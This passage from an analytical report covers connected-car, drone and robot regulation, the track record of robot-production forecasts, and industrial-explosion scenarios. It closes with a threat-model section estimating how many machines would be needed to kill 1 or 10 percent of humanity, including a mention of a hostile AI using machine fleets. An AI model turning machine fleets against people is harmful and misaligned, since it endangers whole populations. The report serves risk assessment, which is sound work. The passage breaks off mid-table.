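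Companies mostly objected to the rule's breadth. The department first considered regulating six vehicle systems, including batteries and driver assistance, but narrowed the list to two after industry comments. The supplier association MEMA asked whether a single line of foreign code would count, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). Ford had to request permission to keep importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus, even though it develops the car's software in the United States. Volvo Cars, which China's Geely controls, received an authorisation in 2026.

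The rule mainly affects who controls future connected cars rather than how many there are. It doesn't remove any cars from the road, and most buyers who can't get a Chinese car will presumably buy another connected one.

Congress may pass a stricter law. Its negotiators announced a deal on the Connected Vehicle Security Act on 2 December 2026, and the House of Representatives was due to vote the following week. The bill needs a two-thirds majority there because it is under a fast-track procedure, according to Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*. It would ban Chinese vehicles for at least 15 years, and the Commerce Department could then extend the ban five years at a time. The House text also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible*. Neither chamber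 had passed the bill as of 4 December, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026).

The sponsors want to protect American jobs as well as drivers' data. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar argued that Congress should act before Chinese cars arrive in large numbers, as they have in Europe.

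An earlier Senate version of the bill could have banned cars from any maker more than 15 percent Chinese-owned. *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) reports that some senators feared this would hit European carmakers and raise costs for American electric-car makers. *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (IANS, 2026) reports that MEMA supports the bill, and that several carmakers have welcomed it but want to negotiate the details.

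Like the existing rule, the bill would mainly prevent a Chinese-controlled fleet from developing in the United States. But it could also slow the growth of Waymo, an American operator, which might no longer be able to import Ojai vans unless the final text makes an exception.

### US limits on foreign drones and robots

In December 2025 the FCC stopped approving new models of drones and main drone components made in any foreign country. Companies can still import and sell models approved earlier. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), the US government soon exempted some drones it considered safe and those with enough American content, and later exempted toy drones. The government based the restrictions on the risks of misuse by hostile actors and foreign access to data, and did not cite a particular number of drones as a reason.

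The FCC has since proposed going further:

- In July 2026 it proposed ending imports and sales of previously approved drones from nine companies. Owners could still fly the drones they have, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026).
- In August it proposed withdrawing sales approval from drones with certain "military-grade" sensors, including DJI's Air 3S and Mini 5 Pro, according to Space War's *The FCC's August 2026 notice would retroactively pull sales clearance* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *FCC moves to ban LiDAR-equipped foreign drones from US* noted that this could also affect the swarms used in light shows.

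DJI called the plan to withdraw approved drones a "total reversal", as reported in TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC*.

Unlike the car rule, these limits could shrink the American fleet. The average hobby drone lasts only about three years, so the number in use would fall quickly if sales of approved models ended and American makers couldn't supply enough replacements. But imports had already collapsed in 2025, before the December ban could have had much effect.

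The FCC applied a similar ban to mobile robots on 28 July 2026. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that the ban covers networked robots over 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any dock. It therefore applies to humanoids, warehouse robots, pavement robots and many household robots, but not to fixed factory arms. A robot counts as foreign unless its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65 percent of its component cost. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029.

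According to the FCC (2026), security agencies feared supply disruptions, surveillance and outsiders taking control of the robots. Their evidence included a software flaw that exposed camera feeds and maps from thousands of household robots. Those robots are a tiny part of the household fleet, but the Foundation for American Innovation argues that restricting foreign robots early is cheaper than doing so later, because American suppliers can develop before foreign models become hard to replace.

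A MassRobotics survey in August 2026 found the industry divided. Companies manufacturing in the United States tended to see an advantage, while those relying on foreign parts expected costly disruption. In a separate dispute over tariffs, the Association for Advancing Automation urged the government in its *A3 Section 232 Public Comment* not to tax robots and parts that American companies need.

The ban applies only to new models, so it doesn't shrink the existing fleet. It could have made that fleet less safe, because FCC rules would have stopped makers from sending older robots even basic security updates. The FCC waived this restriction until at least January 2029 for software that protects consumers.

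Foreign makers can apply for an exemption until January 2028, but they must submit a plan to move production to the United States. Over time, the policy should give American companies control of more of the country's robots. The effect on the world total will probably be small, since Chinese customers account for most humanoid demand.

### Different approaches in China and Europe

A Chinese standard will increase the number of cars that companies can manage remotely, without changing who runs the fleet. From January 2027, newly approved models with driver-assistance systems must support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management, which officials present as a safety measure (Kong, 2026, *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*).

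In Europe, Chinese brands had 14.6 percent of new-car sales in September 2026, up from 10.7 percent in the second quarter. Europeans buy roughly 13 million new cars a year, so at the September share Chinese brands would sell about 1.9 million of them. By Sullivan's reasoning, they would have 19 to 28 million cars on European roads after 10 to 15 years, though several companies would each control part of that fleet.

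The Italian government took a narrower step by limiting how many board members a large Chinese shareholder could appoint at the tyre maker Pirelli. Pirelli had warned that having this shareholder could lead to a US ban on one of its products. Pirelli also decided to make the product in the United States.

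## How far the projections can be trusted

Forecasts for driverless vehicles, drones and robots have been both too high and too low. Companies that promised a service before they could run it were usually years too early, while some forecasts for machines already in production were far too low. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and it had none. The bank Morgan Stanley underestimated shipments of humanoid robots in China in 2026, raising its initial forecast of 14,000 to 28,000 in January and 50,000 in June, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*.

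### Old forecasts and what happened

| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon delivers by drone within about five years | December 2013 | First customer deliveries in late 2022 | About four years late |
| 451,800 US commercial drones in 2022 (FAA) | 2018 | 424,516 registered at the end of 2025 | Too high |
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | April 2019 | None in 2020; about 1,841 registered in Texas in late November 2026 | Far too high |
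| About 3,500 Waymo cars by the end of 2026 | May 2025 | 3,791 on 20 April 2026 | Too low |
| A million Waymo rides a week by the end of 2026 | December 2025 | More than half a million in November 2026 | Almost certainly too high |
| 14,000 humanoids shipped in China in 2026 (Morgan Stanley) | By January 2026 | About 30,000 in nine months | Less than half the true number |

The last outcome is an estimate that combines Counterpoint's count of 38,000 humanoids worldwide with IDC's finding that about 78 percent of first-half shipments were in China. The two drone figures in the FAA row aren't quite comparable, because the 2025 total leaves out lapsed registrations. The forecast would look more accurate against a count that included every registration ever made.

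Waymo beat its forecast for fleet size but seems likely to miss its forecast for rides. At the pace in its recall filings, it passed the forecast 3,500 cars around February 2026, about ten months early. In *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025), Waymo wrote that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. According to FutureSearch (2026), an AI forecasting company, Waymo's published weekly figure doubled from 250,000 in April 2025 to 500,000 in late March 2026, then stayed at "over half a million" until at least 17 November. The true number has probably risen, since Waymo's weekly driverless mileage grew by about half between the second quarter and late November. FutureSearch estimates 550,000 to 700,000 rides a week.

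Reaching the target of a million rides a week required many more cars. With 4,488 cars, each would have to complete about 32 rides a day, roughly double the current rate. The 8,000 cars that Waymo reportedly wanted by the end of the year would lower that to about 18, close to the current rate.

Cautious forecasters have also been wrong. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) already counted this as correct. He expected Waymo to grow from five major cities to ten in 2026, and saw no way for it to reach 50 in 2027. By September it was serving 15, according to Stumpf. His 2018 forecast still looks safe, but a "no earlier than" forecast fails only if progress is faster than expected, so a good record with such forecasts is little help in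 estimating how fast a fleet will grow.

### Why forecasts miss

Many of the failed forecasts came from companies predicting their own growth, and those companies had a reason to be optimistic. Musk made his forecast at an event for Tesla's investors. Neolix's target of 150,000 delivery vans appeared about two months before the company raised nearly $400 million.

Independent analysts partly rely on the same plans. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast in June partly because more Chinese companies, including the carmaker Xpeng, had announced mass production by the end of the year, according to Chen. If those companies are too optimistic, the bank's forecast will be too high.

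Analysts can also go wrong by extending a short run of growth. Morgan Stanley based its January increase on "the latest 2025 numbers and current progress", tech360.tv reported. In June the bank raised its forecast for 2030 from 262,000 robots to 446,000. Both forecasts imply similar annual growth from 2026 to 2030, about 75 percent in the old one and 73 percent in the new one. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from a higher starting point, so a few good months in 2026 raised the 2030 forecast by 70 percent.

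Longer extrapolations are even more sensitive to the assumed growth rate. Humanoid production has recently doubled about every six months. If that continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031, according to the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Denain and Rivière consider this figure very speculative because the growth started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

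Forecasts are often too high because regulation delays deployment. Amazon had only prototype drones in 2013 and did not get the FAA certificate it needed until 2020. But regulators can also grant many approvals at once, as the FAA did when it approved 22 Amazon hubs in one day, so a forecast based on a year with few approvals can be too low.

An accident can stop a fleet. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the service at the end of 2024. Waymo has had milder setbacks. It withdrew from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, according to Brooks, and again in November. A smooth growth curve doesn't account for such interruptions, and forecasters can't know when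 they will happen.

### Factories, gears and other limits

Even with unlimited orders, robot makers would need factories, workers and parts. Denain and Rivière estimate that in 2025 manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. Their estimate for four-legged robots suggests that the rough range of 20,000 to 50,000 shipped that year is too low.

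Building a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or six to nine if money is not a constraint. Elsewhere it typically takes two years or more. In Western countries, converting an existing car plant is faster than building a new factory, and takes about six to ten months in the United States.

Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 10 square kilometres of factory floor and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. This estimate relies heavily on one American factory, Agility's RoboFab, which makes 150 to 500 robots a year and aims for 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume it could reach 60 percent of that target. The resulting output per square metre is similar to that of car plants, which make about one vehicle a year per square metre. At that density, converting every car plant in the world would yield roughly 80 million humanoids a year. Scaling by weight instead would give more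 than a billion, because a car weighs about 20 times as much as a humanoid.

Gears are a tighter limit. A precision gearbox, or reducer, turns the fast but weak rotation of a small motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Denain and Rivière's example of a humanoid has six planetary reducers, often in joints that bear heavy loads, and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, and either number leads to the same limit:

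*3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year*

That is eight or nine times the likely output in 2026. The table shows how many humanoids the current world supply of each part could equip if robots took all of it, although other industries need these parts too.

| Part | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (compact gears for wrists and fingers) | 1,000,000 |
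| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Two parts suppliers are each preparing for about twice the humanoid market of 2026, rather than for millions of robots. Leaderdrive, a Chinese maker of strain wave reducers, increased its capacity from 50,000 reducers a month in early 2026 to about 70,000 by June and planned to reach 100,000 to 120,000 by the end of the year, according to *行业跨入“早期商业化”阶段！大摩大幅上调中国人形机器人出货预测* (卜, 2026), from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. At 12 reducers per robot, the planned capacity would equip 100,000 to 120,000 humanoids a year. Hengli wants its Mexican plant to make enough screws for about 100,000 robots.

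Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 if orders don't surge, and think it could grow 10 to 30 times if they do. More dexterous robot hands would use up some of the increase, because each extra finger joint may need its own motor and gear. If most makers chose very complex hands, each robot could need three times as many reducers.

Batteries are much less of a problem. The world makes about two billion kilowatt-hours of battery capacity a year, so ten million humanoids with two-kilowatt-hour batteries would need about 1 percent of that. Chips are harder to judge. A robot needs few compared with a data centre, but the large AI models that might control it run on chips that compete for capacity at the same advanced factories.

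China makes roughly nine-tenths of the strongest rare-earth magnets, which make small motors powerful. It began requiring export licences for several rare earths in April 2025, and Musk said that month that the restrictions were affecting Tesla's Optimus robot. The quantities needed look manageable. If a humanoid contains 2 to 4 kilograms of magnets, ten million humanoids would need 20,000 to 40,000 tonnes, perhaps a tenth to a fifth of current world output. Both the weight per robot and the world total are rough figures.

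To combine these limits, Denain and Rivière imagine that demand for useful robots jumps at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, makers could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. Drones are simpler to make, and 100 to 200 million a year looks achievable. Nearly all published forecasts for humanoids in 2030 are below 1.5 million, so growth will probably depend on whether makers can build robots that enough companies want to buy, rather than on how many they can produce.

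### How fast cars and smartphones grew

Humanoid production in 2026 is close to American car production in 1908. American carmakers sold about 63,500 cars in 1908 and 548,000 in 1914, so sales doubled roughly every two years. Smart Analytics Global expects a similar increase in humanoids, from 60,000 to 500,000, in four years instead of six.

Smartphones also took about six years to grow eightfold, from roughly 120 million in 2007 to a billion in 2013. They started from a base 2,000 times larger, but the mobile phone industry already had the factories, suppliers and customers. Humanoid makers have a similar but smaller advantage, since they can use motors, batteries and cameras developed for cars and phones. By these standards, growth of 70 percent a year would be fast but not extraordinary.

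Wars have produced faster growth. US production of fighter planes grew by 25 percent a year before the country entered the Second World War and nearly tripled each year during the war. Denain and Rivière conclude from such cases that a sudden jump in demand raises the yearly growth multiple by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. This would mean doubling every five to eight months for four-legged robots, and every 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

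That range leaves out the two most extreme examples. American synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to growing by a factor of 4.65 a year, while the war in Ukraine raised the annual growth factor for small attack drones only from 1.11 to 1.32. Wartime governments could also order car factories to make tanks, which a robot company can't do.

### Robots that help build robots

The fastest projections assume that AI can design and run factories and that robots do the physical work. Today, a company that builds twice as many factories needs roughly twice as many workers, and the workforce grows slowly. If robots could staff the factories, each generation of robots could build a larger next generation.

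The research organisation Forethought described this process in *The Industrial Explosion*. First, AI directs human workers, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the factories and robots together can build a copy of themselves about once a year. Growth speeds up as experience makes production more efficient. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

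*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, puts dates on a similar process. In it, superintelligent AI arrives at the end of 2027, and the United States and China waive many rules for new industrial zones. By the end of 2028, these zones make a million robots a month. Their economy would double in about a year on its own, and it grows even faster because they trade with the rest of the economy. One reason the scenario gives for this pace is that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year.

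Makers already sell nearly three million household robots a month, so a million robots a month would be unremarkable if vacuum cleaners count. Makers shipped about 5,300 humanoids a month in the third quarter of 2026, so humanoid output would have to double about every four months to reach a million a month by the end of 2028.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, takes a more systematic approach, using US government tables from 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A car plant, for example, buys steel, and a steelworks buys electricity and machinery. He adds the robots and chips that would replace human workers, then calculates the fastest the whole system could grow if it reinvested its output. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which sets out the method, calls this maximum rate the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who worked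 out how to find it.

A simplified version shows why the share reinvested matters so much:

*doubling time in years = 0.69 ÷ (share reinvested × net yearly output per unit of capital)*

Binder finds that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. For the simplified formula to give that result, each unit of capital must produce about 0.83 units of net output a year. Reinvesting everything would then cut the doubling time to ten months, close to Binder's result of roughly a year. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

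Binder expects growth in the early years to be much slower than the maximum rate, because the first robot factories must compete for machine tools and construction workers. He expects electricity generation to double in about four years and overall production to double in several years. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of robots within a few years.

| Model | Doubling time | Main assumptions |
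|---|---|---|
| Forethought | About a year at first, eventually days or weeks | AI does all mental work; robots replace human workers |
| *AI 2027* | About a year or less | Superintelligence by the end of 2027; governments waive many rules |
| Binder | About a year; closer to two without fossil fuels | AI can do any human job; production methods stay as in 2017 |
| Denain and Rivière | 5 to 16 months, depending on the robot | Sudden demand; people still run the factories |

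The growth in the last row may look surprisingly fast for a model with no robots building robots, because it covers only one kind of product, whose output can grow quickly by taking parts and workers from the rest of the economy. The other three rows cover an entire industrial system, including the mines and power stations.

### What critics dispute

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the models underestimate how long it takes to make robots cheap and durable. He debates the question with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and break after a few days. Lee cites Starship's pavement robots, which seemed to work well when he visited the company about six years earlier. The fleet is much larger now, but the robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects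 that repairs, human help and thin profit margins slowed its growth.

Cotra thinks robots' control software is a bigger problem than their bodies. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing designs more useful. She and Lee also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because it is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

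Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot with all of a human's physical abilities to 100 million or more robots. To grow from the roughly 65,000 humanoids shipped so far to 100 million in that time, the total would have to double every 11 to 23 months, which overlaps with Binder's range. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when a good enough robot will exist, rather than how fast production could grow afterwards.

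Binder and Lee also disagree about how much the tasks that robots can't do would limit production. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. Lee points out that the remaining tasks would be scattered across the world, and a worker freed from an office in Ohio couldn't easily fill a job at a mine in Chile. Binder's calculation gives a ceiling, and the real limit would depend on how easily people could move and retrain.

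AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* calls the idea of humanoids building humanoids "neither credible nor realistic" because such robots are expensive, clumsy and slow, and cites a single robotic hand that costs €110,000. Buyers seem to share some of this doubt. A 6.8 billion yuan purchase plan from China's State Grid includes 5,000 four-legged robots and 3,000 two-armed robots but only 500 humanoids, according to 卜. The objection does little to weaken Binder's model, which relies mostly on robotic arms, self-driving excavators and other specialised machines.

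Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* criticises fast scenarios for assuming that powerful AI will "solve robotics" without specifying which problems it has to solve. Marcus's *The “AI 2027” Scenario* calls that scenario a work of fiction that persuades through storytelling. Both criticisms apply better to the dates in *AI 2027* than to Binder's tables, which start from measured purchases. But Binder has to assume AI that can do any human job, and his calculation can't show when such AI will arrive. In August 2026 he wrote that current systems were not close to that.

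In a related objection from economists, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises forecasts based on models in which output can keep rising in step with capital. Binder doesn't use the usual equations, but he similarly assumes that doubling every machine in his tables doubles production. Shortages would make production grow more slowly than the number of machines. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, but argues that because mining is only about 1 percent of output, even much more expensive minerals would slow growth only slightly. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, but still thought fast growth likely.

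Other critics think the models project growth that is too slow. A contributor to *Some quick thoughts AI 2027*, an online discussion, objected that the scenario relies on human-sized robots building factories for more human-sized robots. A reader of Forethought's article noted that fruit flies can double their mass in one to three days, and suggested using biological machines instead. Nobody has built an industrial machine that works this way, so the comparison shows only that such fast growth is physically possible.

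*AI 2027* projects that factories will be making a million robots a month at the end of 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same authors, found that events were moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario. If that pace continued and applied equally to factories, production would reach a million robots a month between about May 2029 and July 2030. It is doubtful that the pace applies equally to factories, because software can improve for years before anyone builds them.

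To settle their argument, Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoids companies make and how well the robots work. Lee would pay particular attention to price and ease of repair. He said a rapid rise in the number of robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Humanoid shipments in 2026 are already more than double the 2025 total, though most of the robots still don't do ordinary work.

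## How many machines population-scale harm would take

No fleet of remotely controllable machines in 2026 is close to being able to kill 1 percent of humanity by direct violence. Even if every machine caused one death, a very high assumption, humanoid robots would not reach the necessary number until about 2036 under the most optimistic forecasts. Machines could also cause deaths indirectly, by halting transport or by replacing the workers that a hostile AI would otherwise depend on. Fleet size is a weaker guide to those two dangers, because much depends on how long the halt lasts and what work the robots can do.

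### Thresholds

Researchers don't agree on how many deaths make an event a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, set the threshold at the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explains the definition in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the threshold is about 830 million deaths.

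Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI, use a much lower threshold, counting any event that kills at least one million people across several regions within a few years. They chose one million as a middle value because an earlier definition left it unclear whether events with between 10,000 and 10 million deaths counted.

Few countries have lost 1 percent of their people in a disaster other than war, famine or plague. One percent of humanity is about 83 million people, roughly the number who died in the Second World War.

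| Threshold | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Maas and colleagues' minimum | 1 million |
| 1% of the United States | 3.4 million |
| 1% of China | 14 million |
| 1% of humanity | 83 million |
| 10% of humanity | 830 million |

Lasting incapacity also counts as population-scale harm, but the calculations below cover only deaths.

### Deaths per machine

A simple division shows how much harm each machine would have to do on average:

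*deaths per machine = deaths at the threshold ÷ machines available*

To kill 1 percent of humanity, or about 83 million people, the 338.0 million connected cars in use at the end of 2025 would have to cause an average of 83 ÷ 338 = 0.25 deaths each, or one death for every four cars. The 14,000 robotaxis would have to cause about 5,900 deaths each.

| Fleet | Machines | Deaths each, 1% of humanity | Deaths each, 10% of humanity |
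|---|---|---|---|
| Connected cars, end of 2025 | 338.0 million | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Household robots, end of 2026 | About 137 million | 0.6 | 6 |
| Delivery vans, autumn 2026 | 60,000 to 75,000 | 1,100 to 1,400 | 11,000 to 14,000 |
| Humanoids shipped by December 2026 | About 65,000 | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| Robotaxis, December 2026 | About 14,000 | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| Humanoids in 2030, if makers ship 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 75 | 750 |
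| Robotaxis in 2035, if the fleet doubles every year | 7.5 million | 11 | 110 |

This division can only show that a fleet is too small to cause harm on this scale. Today's robotaxis are far too few, because each would have to kill thousands of people, which none could do. The figure for household robots is only 0.6, but that doesn't show they are dangerous, since most are small vacuum cleaners.

The thresholds for single countries are easier to reach, but today's driverless fleets are far too small to reach them. Waymo's 4,488 cars would have to cause about 760 deaths each to kill 1 percent of Americans. China had more than 55,000 driverless delivery vans in mid-2026, and each would have to cause about 250 deaths to kill 1 percent of China's population.

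### Why the figure for cars misleads

A single car can easily kill several people, but the figure of one death for every four connected cars assumes that all 338 million could act together, and they can't. Nearly all of them need a driver. Carmakers can replace the entire software of perhaps 19 to 140 million, and only 1.74 million Teslas had an active subscription to the company's supervised driving system in September 2026. Control of the cars is also divided among many makers.

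A typical private car is also parked more than 90% of the time. After the first wave of crashes, drivers would leave their cars at home, police would close roads, and makers and mobile networks would start cutting connections. An average over the whole fleet leaves out these effects because it counts the last car as equally dangerous as the first.

The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes killed about 1.2 million people worldwide in 2021. At that rate, 83 million deaths would take about 70 years. If the world has around 1.6 billion cars, about one person dies on the road each year for every 1,300 cars, even counting deaths that involve only lorries or motorcycles. The threshold of one death for every four connected cars is more than 300 times that rate. But drivers try hard to avoid crashes, so the ordinary rate is a poor guide to what cars could do if someone were trying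 to cause harm.

The only published death toll for a deliberate attack on a whole fleet is speculative and much lower than the threshold. In 2019 the American campaign group Consumer Watchdog suggested that an attack during rush hour in major US cities could kill about 3,000 people. According to The Hans India's *New cars vulnerable to hacks that could leave thousands dead*, the group spent five months working with more than 20 unnamed whistleblowers from the car industry, who "speculated" about the toll. Consumer Watchdog was campaigning for carmakers to fit a switch that disconnects a car from the internet, so it had little reason to choose a low number.

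The whistleblowers' guess of 3,000 deaths is about one-thousandth of 1 percent of the US population. The United States had more than 40 million connected vehicles around that time, according to *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019), so the guess implies one death for roughly every 13,000 vehicles. At the same rate, all the connected cars in the world would cause about 25,000 deaths. If the guess were a hundred times too low, the total would be 2.5 million, which exceeds Maas and colleagues' minimum but is only 3 percent of 83 million.

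### What millions of military drones have done

The war in Ukraine is the best real-world evidence of what very large numbers of machines can do to people, since both sides use millions of small drones built as weapons. Ukraine made 800,000 military drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, and planned to make 7 million in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The European defence commissioner estimated that Russia could deploy 7 to 9 million in 2026, as quoted in Kohanets (2026), *Russia Could Field Up to 9 Million Drones in 2026*.

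Ukraine's defence ministry counted 302,000 Russian casualties from Ukrainian drones between 1 January and 25 October 2026, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). The figure comes from a warring party, although the ministry says it has video of every strike. It presumably includes serious injuries as well as deaths. *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026), an earlier release from the same ministry, reported about 193,500 soldiers "killed or seriously wounded" by mid-July, and the monthly figures in the later release imply a similar total of roughly 196,000 casualties for the same period.

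Independent estimates broadly support the count. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, attributed 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties to drones in October 2025. For June 2026, Euromaidan Press (2026) put total Russian losses at about 39,300, and the ministry's drone figure for that month is 27,072, or 69 percent. (The same article says that drones cause up to 90 percent of Russian casualties, which doesn't fit these numbers.)

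Euromaidan Press also reports that Russia launched 301,000 small piloted drones that month and that Ukraine was launching 50 percent more, or about 450,000. The number of drones per casualty was therefore:

*450,000 ÷ 27,072 = about 17*

Annual production gives a similar result. At the planned rate of 7 million a year, Ukraine would have made about 5.7 million drones by 25 October, or 19 for every casualty. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries through the defense ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, so actual output may be higher than planned, which would raise the number of drones per casualty.

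Many of the drones were aimed at vehicles, equipment and other drones, so the ratio would be lower if all of them had been aimed at people. Soldiers also have training and equipment for avoiding drones that most civilians lack. The ratio is therefore only a rough guide to what machines could do elsewhere. But these drones were purpose-built weapons with trained pilots, and hijacked delivery vans or shop robots are unlikely to do much better.

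Multiplying a casualty rate by a larger fleet can badly overstate the number of casualties. Ukraine's verified drone strikes on all targets rose from about 106,000 in January to 200,000 in June, while monthly Russian casualties from drones fell slightly, from 29,572 to 27,072. The ministry does not explain the difference, but Ukrainian units may have turned to other targets, or Russian troops may have become harder to reach.

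Civilian deaths have been far fewer. Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians between February 2022 and April 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Their monthly toll has since risen to 64 in May 2026, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — May 2026* (2026). Missiles and long-range drones killed another 115 that month.

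Weapons of all kinds have killed almost 18,000 civilians in Ukraine since February 2022, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026). UN monitors count only deaths they can verify, so the true number is probably higher. One percent of Ukraine's pre-war population would be about 410,000 people. After more than four and a half years of full-scale war, the verified civilian toll is less than a twentieth of that, although it is rising quickly. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026) gives 372 civilian deaths for October, about twice as many as a year earlier. These figures exclude military deaths, which are far higher on both sides.

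### Estimates for autonomous weapons

Most researchers who have considered the question think that armed drones that choose their own targets are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, expect small killer drones to add to global instability rather than cause a catastrophe on their own. They also doubt that malicious software affecting only one kind of system, such as cars or home robots, could cause human extinction. But they think extinction would be possible if an attack affected "billions of sophisticated robots with a large degree of autonomy".

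The argument depends on how powerful the machines are as well as how many exist, so household robot vacuums hardly count. The world is far from having billions of capable robots. Morgan Stanley's forecast of one billion humanoids by 2050 is among the highest.

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, an article from about 2018, Turchin puts the chance of extinction through drone swarms at around 1 percent, a figure based on judgement rather than calculation. For this to happen, he argues, drones would have to become extremely cheap, defences would have to lag behind, advanced AI would have to arrive late, and governments would have to build swarms for use against whole populations. He considers it much more likely that drones would be one part of a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons.

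Turchin's expectations for production were too high. He thought advances in manufacturing could allow tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s, and cited a projection of 67 million consumer drone sales in 2021. According to Maas and colleagues, consumers bought only about 5 million in 2020.

Maas and colleagues made the opposite mistake when they concluded that autonomous weapons were unlikely to kill a million people in the near future, partly because they thought factories could not make enough of them. They cited a 2019 industry forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Ukraine alone made nearly 50 times that total in 2025, though most of its drones are presumably much smaller and simpler than the ones in the forecast. Maas and colleagues did acknowledge that a motivated state could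 raise production quickly, and that large-scale attacks could become feasible if commercial factories switched to making weapons.

Their argument about production is therefore much weaker now. Their conclusion has held up better, since millions of drones a year have not killed a million people in Ukraine. They also argued that states have little reason to build swarms for this purpose because they already have weapons that kill on a larger scale. They thought terrorists could hardly prepare a global attack unnoticed.

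Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* treats indirect effects as the greater concern. It calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" that could help start a war between great powers, possibly a nuclear one, that kills millions or even billions of people. Most of those deaths would come from other weapons, and a few machines in the wrong place could matter more than a large fleet.

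### When direct violence could cross the thresholds

Any crossing date depends on the number of deaths assumed for each machine. One death per machine is a generous upper figure, about 17 times the casualty rate of Ukraine's drones. The Ukrainian rate is more realistic, though using it here counts serious injuries as deaths. The table applies both rates to a death toll of 1 percent of humanity. The humanoid dates use Roland Berger's optimistic and baseline forecasts, and assume steady growth between the forecast years and a ten-year working life for each robot.

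| Assumption | Machines needed | Humanoids reach this number | Robotaxis reach this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death per machine | 83 million | 2036 to 2039 | 2039, if the fleet doubles every year |
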